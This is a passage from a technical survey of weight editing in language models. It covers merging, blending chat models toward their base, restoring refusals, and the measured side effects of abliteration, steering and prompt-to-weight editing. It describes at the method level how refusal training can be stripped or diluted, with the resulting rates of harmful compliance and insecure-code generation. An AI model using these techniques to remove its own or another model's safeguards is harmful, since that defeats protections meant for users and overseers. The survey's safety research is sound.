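Here one of the models being merged refused almost nothing, yet every merge refused more than 80% of the harmful requests. This looks like the opposite of one unsafe model making the whole merge unsafe. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the sizes of the two task vectors. The vectors are nearly at right angles, so they do not cancel each other, but the refusal vector is four to five times as long as the other in every layer. Equal weights therefore do not give the two behaviors equal influence. TIES adds to the imbalance because it keeps the larger change when two changes have opposite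 signs, and the larger change came from the refusal vector in 73.5% of these conflicts.

The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. To test whether this difference explained the result, the researchers repeated the experiment with 9,000 examples for each. The model merged by plain averaging then refused 58.8% of the harmful requests. The model merged using DARE with TIES refused only 29.2% and graded 20.0% of the prompts correctly, while models merged with the other methods graded at most 10.5% correctly. Vector size clearly matters, but it is not the whole explanation. The smaller refusal vector also came from a model that refused less, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two causes.

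The merged models lost the ability to report how harmful a prompt is. Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting the recognition of harm, which the grading test doesn't quite show. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, while the original Gemma scored 0.3%, so the test must depend heavily on whether the model replies in the expected format. A merged model that answers a grading prompt with a refusal gets no credit, even if its activations still represent how harmful the prompt is. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original.

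### Blending a chat model back toward its base

A merge can also combine a chat model with the base model it came from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried this because post-training makes models overconfident. On a hard knowledge test, the chat version of Gemma 3 12B scored 39.8%, and its confidence was off by an average of 53 percentage points. The base model scored 42.4%, and its confidence was off by 2 points. An equal blend of the two scored 44.1%, higher than either model alone, with a confidence error of about 27 points.

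The same blending removes part of the safety training. A blend with a share λ of the chat model is approximately

θ = θ(chat) − (1 − λ)τ

where τ is the chat vector, the task vector for all of post-training. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting an alignment vector can turn a safety-tuned model back into an unaligned one.

Hu and colleagues measured safety with ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, where higher scores are safer. They also used WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like format and length. These are some of the results for Gemma 3 12B:

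| Share of chat model (λ) | ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 |

Blending the base model into the chat model lowers the safety score much faster than the instruction-following score. Blending in 10% of the base model removed about two thirds of the chat model's advantage on ToxiGen, while IFEval dropped by less than one point. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same blend lowered ToxiGen from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. WMDP scores barely changed in either family, as one would expect if post-training mainly changes what a model will say and leaves its knowledge in place.

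WMDP measures what a model knows and ToxiGen concerns hateful statements, so neither safety test measures refusals. Gemma's ToxiGen score is also almost constant from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, which may mean that these models give nearly the same answer to every statement. The chat vector experiments of 2023 provide more direct evidence. A Chinese model with only half of Llama 2's post-training gave far more unsafe replies to prompts about insults than the same model with all of it.

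### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that blending a chat model with its base model adds no new risk when the base is already public, because anyone who wants a model without safety training can download the base. They call the base model the "Safety Floor" and write that any blend of the two is at least as safe as the base alone.

The harm a model can do depends on both its willingness and its ability to help, but the argument treats safety as a single quantity. A base model may comply with a harmful request and still be a poor assistant, because it tends to continue the text instead of following instructions. The half-and-half Gemma blend has the same ToxiGen score as its base, but its IFEval score is more than twice as high, and its accuracy on hard math problems is 43.0%, compared with 16.3%. If the blend also refuses as little as the base does, it is more useful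 to someone with bad intentions. Hu and colleagues did not measure refusals, so this remains a possibility. However, their results contradict the idea that a blend must be at least as safe as its base, because the Qwen blends score slightly below their base on ToxiGen.

Base models also vary in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, a Llama base model 47.5% and a Ministral base model 29.5%. A likely reason is that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or include safety examples in it. Blending toward a base model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests might remove few refusals of plain requests, but blending toward the Ministral model could remove many.

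A better argument that these blends add little risk is that anyone who can download both models can also abliterate the chat model, which removes most refusals and keeps nearly all its ability to follow instructions. A deliberate attacker therefore already has a better option than blending. The greater danger is to people who blend models to improve accuracy or calibration and don't realize that they have also weakened the safety training. Hu and colleagues advise testing any blend for safety before using it.

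### Restoring refusals by merging

Merging can also repair safety that fine-tuning has damaged. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a simple version, merging the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. This keeps only part of the change that fine-tuning made, so it also dilutes the new skill. RESTA (Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracts the task vector of a deliberately unsafe model.

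*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolates between the task vector for a field such as medicine or finance and the alignment task vector. The resulting Llama 3 models were substantially safer and lost little or none of their specialist ability.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only some of the layers. They first train a separate safe model on between 100 and 2,500 examples of harmful prompts with safe answers. For each layer, they then take V, the difference between the weights of the aligned chat model and those of its base, and compute

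C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and s = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the layer. Multiplying by C emphasizes the directions that post-training changed most, so s is high when fine-tuning changed the layer mainly along those directions. If s is below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, the layer's new change is

αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW(safe)

with α setting how much of the fine-tuning to keep. The other layers stay as they are.

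The table gives results for two models that Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned on grade-school math. Accuracy is for math problems, and the harmful share is how often Llama Guard flagged the models' answers to harmful prompts as unsafe.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Harmful share | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
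| Math fine-tune | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Merging with the original chat model | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

Fine-tuning on harmless math more than doubled Llama's share of harmful responses, and every repair method reversed most of that increase. In Qwen, merging with the original chat model lost about half of the math accuracy gain, while SafeMERGE kept all of it. SafeMERGE also made both models safer than the originals. Some of that advantage must come from the extra safety training that its safe model received, so the method is not purely a direct edit. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data came fairly close to SafeMERGE and requires no merging.

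It is less clear that s identifies unsafe layers, because the matrix VVᵀ gives the same result whether fine-tuning moved the weights in the same direction as post-training or the opposite one. As a result, s does not distinguish an update that strengthens refusals from one that cancels them. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the main directions of the difference between aligned and base models are not specific to safety. SafeMERGE may work largely because it adds safety training to many layers, and less because it picks the right ones.

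Ma and colleagues use a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. They subtract an abliterated model's weights from the chat model's to find the directions that abliteration changed, then delete these directions from a donor's task vector before merging. When the donor was an abliterated Qwen, the merged model carried out 18% of harmful requests instead of 46%, with no loss in math. But about 99% of that donor's task vector lay in the deleted directions, so the repair removed almost everything the donor contributed and left a model close to the original Qwen.

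A harder test used a Qwen donor that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning. Only about 0.1% of its task vector lay in the deleted directions, yet merging it in raised the share of harmful requests carried out from 20% to 47%. The repair lowered that share only to 45%. Fine-tuning had evidently removed refusals through different changes to the weights, which a filter built from an abliterated model did not remove.

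## What else changes in a model whose refusals were removed (2025 to 2026)

Since late 2025, researchers have compared several editing tools and looked for side effects in tasks unrelated to refusing. People who publish abliterated models often present them as the original models minus their refusals. The 2024 results gave this some support, because scores on general tests hardly moved apart from a small fall on TruthfulQA. But those tests mostly measure whether a model can still find the right answer, so they can miss changes in how cautious, confident or agreeable it is. The 2024 results also covered only one carefully chosen edit per model.

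### General abilities

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four public tools on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a year before the November 2026 study of newer models. Heretic, which ran 50 search trials per model, worked on all 16. DECCP and ErisForge make a single edit without a search, and FailSpy's original library supported only five of the models. Young compared scores before and after editing for three models, and math suffered most. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and the KL divergence that Heretic's edit caused at the first token of replies to harmless prompts.

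| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge | KL divergence (Heretic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% | 0.317 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 0.248 |

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so only Yi's 18.8-point loss under Heretic is far larger than chance would explain. On MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag, no edit lowered the score by more than 1.6 points.

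Young suggests that math may suffer because refusal and mathematical reasoning share some of the same mechanisms. Another possible reason is that a math answer takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. But Yi lost nothing under the other two tools, so the damage came from one particular edit and isn't inevitable. The comparison between tools is also incomplete, because Young's main results include counts of remaining refusals only for Heretic, which left Yi refusing 25 of 100 harmful prompts. The tools that did less damage may have preserved more ability by removing fewer refusals.

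The last column shows that KL divergence can mislead when used to check an edit. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence of the three models and still lost 4.5 points, while Mistral had the highest and lost almost nothing. A measurement at the first token cannot detect a mistake that occurs a hundred tokens later. In the November 2026 study, Young likewise found that a low first-token divergence did not guarantee a small loss of ability.

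### Does a more careful edit avoid the cost?

*What does abliteration actually cost*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, examines an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. The model scored 0.6 points below the original on MMLU (83.8% against 84.4%), but 6.9 points below it on one form of TruthfulQA (51.4% against 58.3%). The publisher, huihui-ai, describes its own procedure as crude. The procedure takes the refusal direction from one preset layer and does not test whether another layer would work better.

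The post's author suspected that this crudeness caused about three quarters of the loss, and tested this by editing the original model again with the full selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues. In a new run of all three versions, the original scored 58.4%, the downloaded edit 51.3% and the careful edit 52.2%, so better selection recovered only 0.9 of the 7.0 points lost. The careful edit also removed refusals more thoroughly, leaving none on 39 test prompts, while the downloaded version left seven.

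In this model, then, a badly chosen direction explains little of the loss. The editing method might still matter, because both versions delete a single direction. A community model card hosted by FriendliAI lists losses on the same test of 3.2 points for a Heretic edit, 7.0 for the huihui-ai version and 8.2 for an edit that changes eight kinds of weight matrix across 63 layers. This is weak evidence, and a fair comparison would need edits that remove the same number of refusals.

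A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that the model has lost knowledge or that it repeats popular falsehoods more readily. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a follow-up from July, tries to separate the two with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with 87.3% accuracy before the careful edit and 86.7% after it. But given a true and a false answer, the model chose the true one 46.3% of the time after the edit, down from 49.9%.

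The difference grew when the models wrote their own answers to 790 questions. The share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6% in Qwen and from 42.2% to 47.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, but stayed near 31% in Gemma 2 9B. The edited Qwen had a KL divergence of only 0.034 on harmless prompts, so it would have passed the usual check.

These figures need replication. Each model was edited once, the two AI judges came from the same model family, and LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post under a rule against AI-written text. A working probe shows that the activations still separate true from false, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Still, the lack of change in Gemma makes it less likely that the judges were simply harsher on edited models.

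### Stock predictions with nothing to refuse

The questions in TruthfulQA are close to subjects that models refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects when models predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall over a week, a task far from the subjects models refuse.

Fafuła tested the official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each from huihui-ai. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. For each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, in each of 18 weeks, the models read the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate between experts. Each model had to bet on a rise or a fall, state its confidence from 0 to 1, choose a time horizon, list the main risks, and write a one-sentence "confession" about the weakness of its decision. Fafuła ran every case five times on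 each model, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing once, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly price movements are also close to a coin flip. A consistent difference between two versions of a model therefore reflects an inclination and not better forecasting. This is how the edited versions differed from the originals:

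| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The rise in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła predicted it in a plan registered before the experiment, and the 95% intervals, 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, are well above zero. Fafuła also registered a prediction that the original models would make more low-confidence decisions (0.45 or lower) than the edited models, but these made up at most 0.2% of decisions in each of the four models. A third registered prediction, about words of doubt, held, but Fafuła fixed the list of words only after the run and so treats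 the result as exploratory.

Qwen's average confidence rose by about a tenth of the scale, while Gemma's fell by less than a hundredth. Both shifts are statistically clear. Gemma's change is easier to see in its share of decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower, which rose from 16% to 30%, although Fafuła chose that cutoff after seeing the data. Gemma remained decisive despite its lower confidence, since repeated runs of a case nearly always produced the same bet, as they did in the other three models.

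The rise in the Polish market, whose main index gained 15.4% during the period, does not explain the edited models' greater optimism. Both versions of each model received identical material, and the edited versions also gave more optimistic answers in weeks when the market fell (by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen). A general loss of ability is also unlikely, because every answer had the required format and the two versions of Qwen followed the instructions equally well. When naming an event that would change its answer, edited Gemma gave a concrete figure in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the unedited version.

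Anyone who compares a downloaded edit with its original could also be measuring differences in packaging or compression. Huihui-ai had packaged its edited Gemma with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges messages into a prompt, and the template garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated all 5,400 decisions with the correct template. An earlier pilot, which compared two versions compressed by different methods, had suggested that the edit removes low-confidence decisions. When the models were uncompressed, the edited Gemma made more of these decisions than the original.

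Fafuła gives two reasons why the edited models were not just speaking more freely. No refusals were holding back their views, and freer speech should have raised confidence in both model families. The first reason rules out hidden refusals, but safety training might also teach a milder caution that the edit might weaken. The second depends heavily on Gemma's small shift.

Some evidence suggests that the edit reduces caution short of refusal. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compares a Llama model with an abliterated version on legal translation and summarization. AI judges found that the original sanitized 12.3% of its summaries and the edited version 3.7%. A manual check found cases where the original left out crucial details of an offense and the edited model kept them. This side effect is useful here because courts need those details.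 The same edit also raised the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests from 14.5% to 55.5%.

The stock experiment cannot show how widely the changes extend. It used one task, one language, one role and one 18-week period, and both edited models came from one publisher whose procedure isn't fully public. Optimism about shares might be part of a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable, but testing that would require other kinds of task. The experiment also didn't include a model edited along a random direction, so it can't rule out that a different edit of similar size would have had the same effect.

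The edited models were no better at forecasting. Edited Gemma earned more than the original when the market rose and lost more when it fell, as one would expect from a model that bets on rises more often.

### Willingness and ability

A model can fail at a task because it refuses or because it lacks the skill. Removing refusals can fix only the first problem.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They steered the models by deleting a refusal direction from the activations at run time, without permanently editing the weights. They gave the models 30 authorized security tasks, such as repairing flawed code, and ten harmful requests.

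| Version | Security score (0 to 1) | Security tasks refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| Random direction deleted | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |

The security score barely rose, partly because the original models refused few of these tasks. Deleting a random direction reduced those refusals as much as deleting the refusal direction did, but only deleting the refusal direction made the models comply with more of the harmful requests, from 3 of 30 answers to 14. Fine-tuning on 240 security examples raised the score to 0.87, so refusal was not the main limit on these models' scores. The models are very small by current standards, and a permanent edit at every layer could have different effects.

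In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They wanted examples of insecure code to train programs that detect security flaws, so they asked each model to rewrite safe Python code to include one common type of flaw. Each model made three attempts at each of 50 short snippets and 20 longer web applications. Two of the researchers checked every result that an automatic detector flagged.

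| Model and samples | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, longer | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B, short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B, longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B, short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B, longer | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14B, short | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

After the edit, refusals were at or near zero everywhere. The 14B model went from refusing every request to succeeding at about nine in ten, so it already had the ability. The 3B model had rarely refused, and the edit did not help it. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. The 7B model also seems to have had most of its ability before the edit, when it succeeded in about 81% of the longer cases it did not refuse, close to its 90% success rate afterwards.

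Model size made a large difference between 3B and 7B but little above 7B, perhaps because the task was too easy to separate the larger models. All three models belong to one family. Within those limits, an edit is most dangerous in a model that is already capable and refuses often. A low refusal rate in a weak model is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports mixed results from models given tools and 30 security tasks in a closed test environment, with five attempts at each task. An "uncensored" version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of its attempts, compared with 0.7% for the official version. For the 26B model, the rates were 10.7% and 0.0%. An abliterated Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 2.0% of its attempts, compared with 5.3% for the original, and an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B could not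 use the tools reliably.

The uncensored versions also did better on ordinary coding tasks, where there is little reason to refuse, so Gemma's gain may not come only from ability that refusals had been hiding. These versions came from a third party and may differ from the official models in other ways, so we can't conclude from the comparison that removing refusals caused the gain.

### Why deleting one direction has side effects

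One candidate cause is that the refusal direction contains more than refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject, grammar and tone, and a difference-in-means picks up all of it. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, writes the measured vector as

r = s + Σ αₖaₖ

where s is the refusal signal, each aₖ is a direction for something else, such as coding, logic or negative sentences, and αₖ is how much of it got mixed in. Deleting r weakens all of these together. Cristofano measures the other directions with small sets of contrasting prompts, estimates their share of r by regression, and subtracts it before editing. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the standard edit and the cleaned one both removed every refusal on the test set, but the KL divergence on ordinary text was 2.088 for the standard edit and only 0.044 for the cleaned one.

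Cleaning the direction may not explain all of this large difference. At the one layer with detailed figures, in a smaller Qwen model, the other directions accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in r, so the cleaned direction there must be almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Cristofano also adjusted the strength of the cleaned edit at each layer and repeated it in several passes, which could have reduced the divergence. The tests on math and code compare the cleaned models only with the originals, so they don't show that the standard edit damaged those abilities.

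The other cause Young names is the change in activation scale that norm-preserving edits are meant to prevent. Normalization can spread this change to entries the edit didn't touch. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the next layer rescales its input to length 5. Without the edit, the activation stays (3, 4). If the edit deletes the second entry, the layer rescales (3, 0) to (5, 0), so the first entry grows by two thirds. The effect is small when an activation has only a small component along the deleted direction, as is often the case for harmless prompts.

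A third possibility is that losing refusal causes the side effects, whatever the removal method. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models built to comply with nearly every request. Most were sycophantic, hard to steer and inconsistent in character. In the study, extra training on questions about character could reduce these problems, so compliance doesn't automatically cause them.

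Experiments could separate these explanations. Deleting the same direction with a norm-preserving edit would test whether scale is responsible. If the extra optimism in Fafuła's task disappeared while refusals stayed low, scale would be the likely cause. Giving the task to models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning would test the third explanation, because nobody deleted a direction from them.

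A random direction is another useful control if deleting it changes the activations as much as the real edit does. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any activation, so deleting one at ordinary strength changes very little. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes such a control, matched for size, in its test of whether models can detect a concept's vector added to their activations. Partly removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models, by 15 to 58 percentage points at the best settings, after subtracting false alarms. The matched random direction brought no improvement at most settings, so for this effect at least, the content of the direction matters more than the size of the change.

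The most direct test of mixed signals is to measure how much the refusal direction overlaps with others. Fafuła proposes comparing it with a direction for optimism or caution in each model, to see whether the overlap predicts which way the behavior shifts. The July post on truthfulness proposes the same comparison with the direction that separates true from false statements. If mixed signals are the cause, the refusal and truth directions should overlap clearly in Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.1 8B, which stated more falsehoods after the edit, and have close to zero overlap in Gemma 2 9B, which did not.

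## Editing style and personality in the weights (2026)

Refusal is a convenient target for an edit because a model either declines a request or answers it, and refusals tend to open with the same few words, whereas cheerfulness, politeness and honesty come in degrees and can affect every sentence of an answer. In 2026, several groups tested whether directions in the residual stream also control these traits. Abliteration deletes a direction, but most of these methods strengthen one or add a component along it.

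### Amplifying a style

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, tried eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. To find the direction for a style, they ran a model on 10,000 harmless instructions, once with a system prompt asking for the style and once without. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and averaged the difference. This gave one candidate direction per layer, and GPT-4o picked the one that produced the best sample answers. They then changed the output matrices in every layer:

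W′ = W ± α r rᵀW

With the minus sign and α = 1, this is weight orthogonalization. The plus sign instead multiplies the matrix's output along r by 1 + α, because rᵀr = 1 gives rᵀW′ = (1 + α)rᵀW. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), the column (2, 1) has a component of 2 along r. With α = 1, the column becomes (3.2, 2.6), whose component along r is 4, and the part perpendicular to r stays the same.

The table gives averages over the eight styles for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o graded the quality of each answer from 1 to 10 and whether the answer followed the style. For DPO, the researchers trained the model on 10,000 examples per style.

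| Version of Llama 3 8B | Quality | Answers in the style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| DPO | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit with α = 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Edit with the best α for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit followed by DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

A single direction can control style, and the tuned edit produced the style more reliably than DPO did. It also reduced quality more than either a prompt or DPO did. Xu and Sheng write that the edit matches system prompts on quality and beats them on adherence, but the system prompt scores higher on both in their averages.

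Small changes in the edit's strength, α, have a large effect. The best values lay between 1.1 and 1.4, which multiply the signal by 2.1 to 2.4. At α = 1.0 the multiplier is only slightly lower, at 2, but fewer than half of the answers followed the style. Compounding may explain some of this difference. Later layers read the strengthened signal, and if that makes them write more along r, the edit strengthens this extra output too.

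The weaker edit also had the lower quality score, which is odd because it disturbs the model less. This is probably because the quality judge was told to count adherence to the style, so a plain answer from a model that was supposed to rap would lose points even if it was correct. The quality column therefore mixes answer quality with adherence to the style, and the original model's 7.89 may not be fully comparable with the other scores.

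Compared with prompting, the edit did best on mixtures of styles. Xu and Sheng added the directions for pessimistic and poetic writing and applied the sum as one direction. The edited model followed the combined style in 95% of answers, compared with 75% for system prompts asking for mixed styles, but its quality was slightly lower (7.36 against 7.55).

An edit also takes up no space in the context window. In a test with an 8,192-token limit, the software discarded the oldest text first, so the system prompt disappeared around turn 36, and so did the style. The edited model kept the style in over 98% of its answers. Software that always keeps the system prompt would avoid this failure, though the prompt would still use some of the space.

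### Side effects of the style edit

The edit lowered the scores of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by about one point or less on six of seven general tests. On the seventh, TruthfulQA, both models lost 3.4 points. Removing refusals had also lowered TruthfulQA scores, which Arditi and colleagues attributed to the test's closeness to topics that models refuse. A style edit leaves the refusals in place, so a similar loss here suggests that part of the damage may come from disturbing the stream in general. But the two edits are different operations, and nobody has compared them at matched strength.

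Changing the style barely weakened refusals. The share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 5% to 7% in Llama 3 and from 2% to 4% in Llama 2. When an edited model refused, it often dropped the style and gave a short standard refusal. Xu and Sheng suspect that the refusal signal is large enough to override the style. They also used the minus sign to delete a direction linked to accepting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. This cut the share of Llama 2's answers to such prompts that were unsafe from 92% to 5%.

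### What amplification cannot do

Amplification only scales what a matrix already writes along r. If the matrix writes nothing along r for some input, it still writes nothing after the edit, whatever the value of α. If it writes −0.5, an edit with α = 1 makes that −1 and pushes the model further from the style.

This can easily happen, because the direction comes from a difference between two averages. Suppose activations average 3 along r with the style prompt and 1 without it. Doubling the level without the prompt gives 2, which is closer to the style. If the averages were 1 and −1, the difference and the direction would be the same, but doubling would give −2, which is farther from it. Adding a constant 2 along r would work in both cases, and a model can store this kind of steering vector as a bias. All eight styles responded to amplification, which suggests that Llama 3 already writes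 a small positive amount along each style direction, even when its answers show no trace of the style.

Like the other edit, a bias can't add a skill. It can supply a signal that the model doesn't produce for a given input, but the later layers must already be able to use that signal.

Xu and Sheng ran into a related limit with complex characters. When they tried to turn a model into a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids, its answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt brought out. The prompt drew that expertise from the same weights, so their explanation for such failures, that edits only activate patterns the model already has, can't be the full explanation here. A single direction seems too coarse to select the expertise, because an orchid specialist has to know different things for different questions, whereas "poetic" changes every answer in roughly the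 same way.

### A separate strength for each component

The rule so far uses one α for every matrix, including matrices that work against the desired behavior. *Steer2Edit* (February 2026) calculates a separate strength for each attention head and each MLP neuron. It starts from steering vectors, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output of every layer. Each is a difference-in-means between responses that show the behavior and responses that don't. A component with output matrix W then receives a rank-one change

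ΔW = λ u kᵀ

where u is the direction in which the output changes, k determines which inputs trigger the change, and λ sets its size. The method finds them in that order.

The edit must change nothing at right angles to the steering vector, so the output direction u must be the steering vector scaled to length one, written v.

Before the edit, the component writes an amount vᵀWh along v for an input h. The method sets the input direction to k = Wᵀv, again scaled to length one, so that the edit is strong for inputs where this amount is large and weak where it is small.

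Putting these two results together gives

ΔW = (λ / ‖Wᵀv‖) v vᵀW

This is Xu and Sheng's rule again, with the fraction in place of ±α. The new part is the last step, which chooses λ. It measures how well the component's average output lines up with the steering vector, using the cosine g between them, and sets

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β))

A larger ρ makes every edit smaller, and β helps set the cutoff for the magnitude of g below which a component stays unchanged. With ρ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.2. A head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, so the edit strengthens it. A head with g = −0.3 writes against the behavior on average and gets λ = −0.5, which weakens that tendency. A head with g = 0.1 doesn't change. The formula needs no gradients, although the researchers searched over a grid of ρ and β values.

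*Steer2Edit* reports average gains of 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness, and 12.2% shorter reasoning, compared with the best of three steering methods at equal performance on other tasks. The results are less favorable when compared with the unedited models. In the table, "target" is the share of jailbreak prompts refused or, for Llama 3 8B, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer. The last two columns give average accuracy on math, programming and common-sense questions.

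| Model | Target before | Target after | Other tests before | Other tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.6% | 97.0% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.9% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.3% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

Qwen kept nearly all its ability, but Llama 2 70B lost almost a third of its accuracy on the other tests. Llama 2 7B also refused 66.4% of harmless prompts that sound risky, up from 60.1%. Full fine-tuning on the same small sets of good examples often did worse because it made models refuse too broadly, but fine-tuning is at a disadvantage with so little data.

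Shortening the model's reasoning also hurt its accuracy, evidently because some of the discarded reasoning was useful. The edited Qwen3 4B Thinking used about 4,100 tokens per problem on the MATH-500 test, down from about 6,700, and answered 44.4% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, correctly. With a variant of the edit that used a different input direction, the model's reasoning on MATH-500 stayed close to its original length, and it answered 67.5% of GPQA correctly.

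The best edits for safety and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length changed many MLP neurons across the layers. The safety result need not conflict with *Localizing Safety Alignment*, which found that copying MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying attention weights, because the component that is easiest to adjust may not be the one that holds most of what safety training changed. Being selective did matter, since Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the other tests fell to zero when the researchers spread the truthfulness edit over all components.

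### Turning a prompt into weights

Xu and Sheng reduce the effect of a style prompt to one direction. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, try to keep more of the prompt's effect. They run a model on the same text with and without an instruction, and compare the outputs of each attention layer. Let a be the output without the instruction and δ the change that the instruction causes. The attention output goes into the first matrix W of the MLP and also directly into the residual stream.

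For the direct path, they average δ over many examples and add the average as a bias. This is the familiar difference-in-means, and they show that it is the constant with the smallest squared error. For the path through the MLP, they want a correction M that makes the matrix respond to a as it would have responded to a + δ:

(W + M)a = W(a + δ), which means Ma = Wδ

No single M can satisfy this exactly for every token, so the method uses the M with the smallest total squared error, found with the known formula for ordinary regression. The method works through the layers in order and repeats the process over batches of examples, without sending an error signal back through the model.

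In Gemma 3 1B, ten examples were enough to store an instruction to add or multiply numbers, and the edited model got every test case right without the instruction. When the task was to rewrite toxic comments politely, 6.2% of the edited model's rewrites were still toxic, about the same as the 6.7% with a written instruction, but they were less similar to the reference versions (62.2 against 68.1 on a similarity scale). The edited model named a country's capital correctly only 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% with the instruction.

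Unlike amplification, the method can also add information, because M may produce outputs that W never produced. When Mazzawi and colleagues stored small made-up dictionaries in the weights, the model recalled every entry from dictionaries of up to four entries and 91% from those with 32. Recall dropped sharply when the questions used a different template from the examples, so the edit partly depended on the form of the question. The researchers didn't test personalities. A character described in a long prompt seems a natural candidate, but it would have to hold up across many kinds of question, which is where this method is weakest.

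### Edits from curved probes

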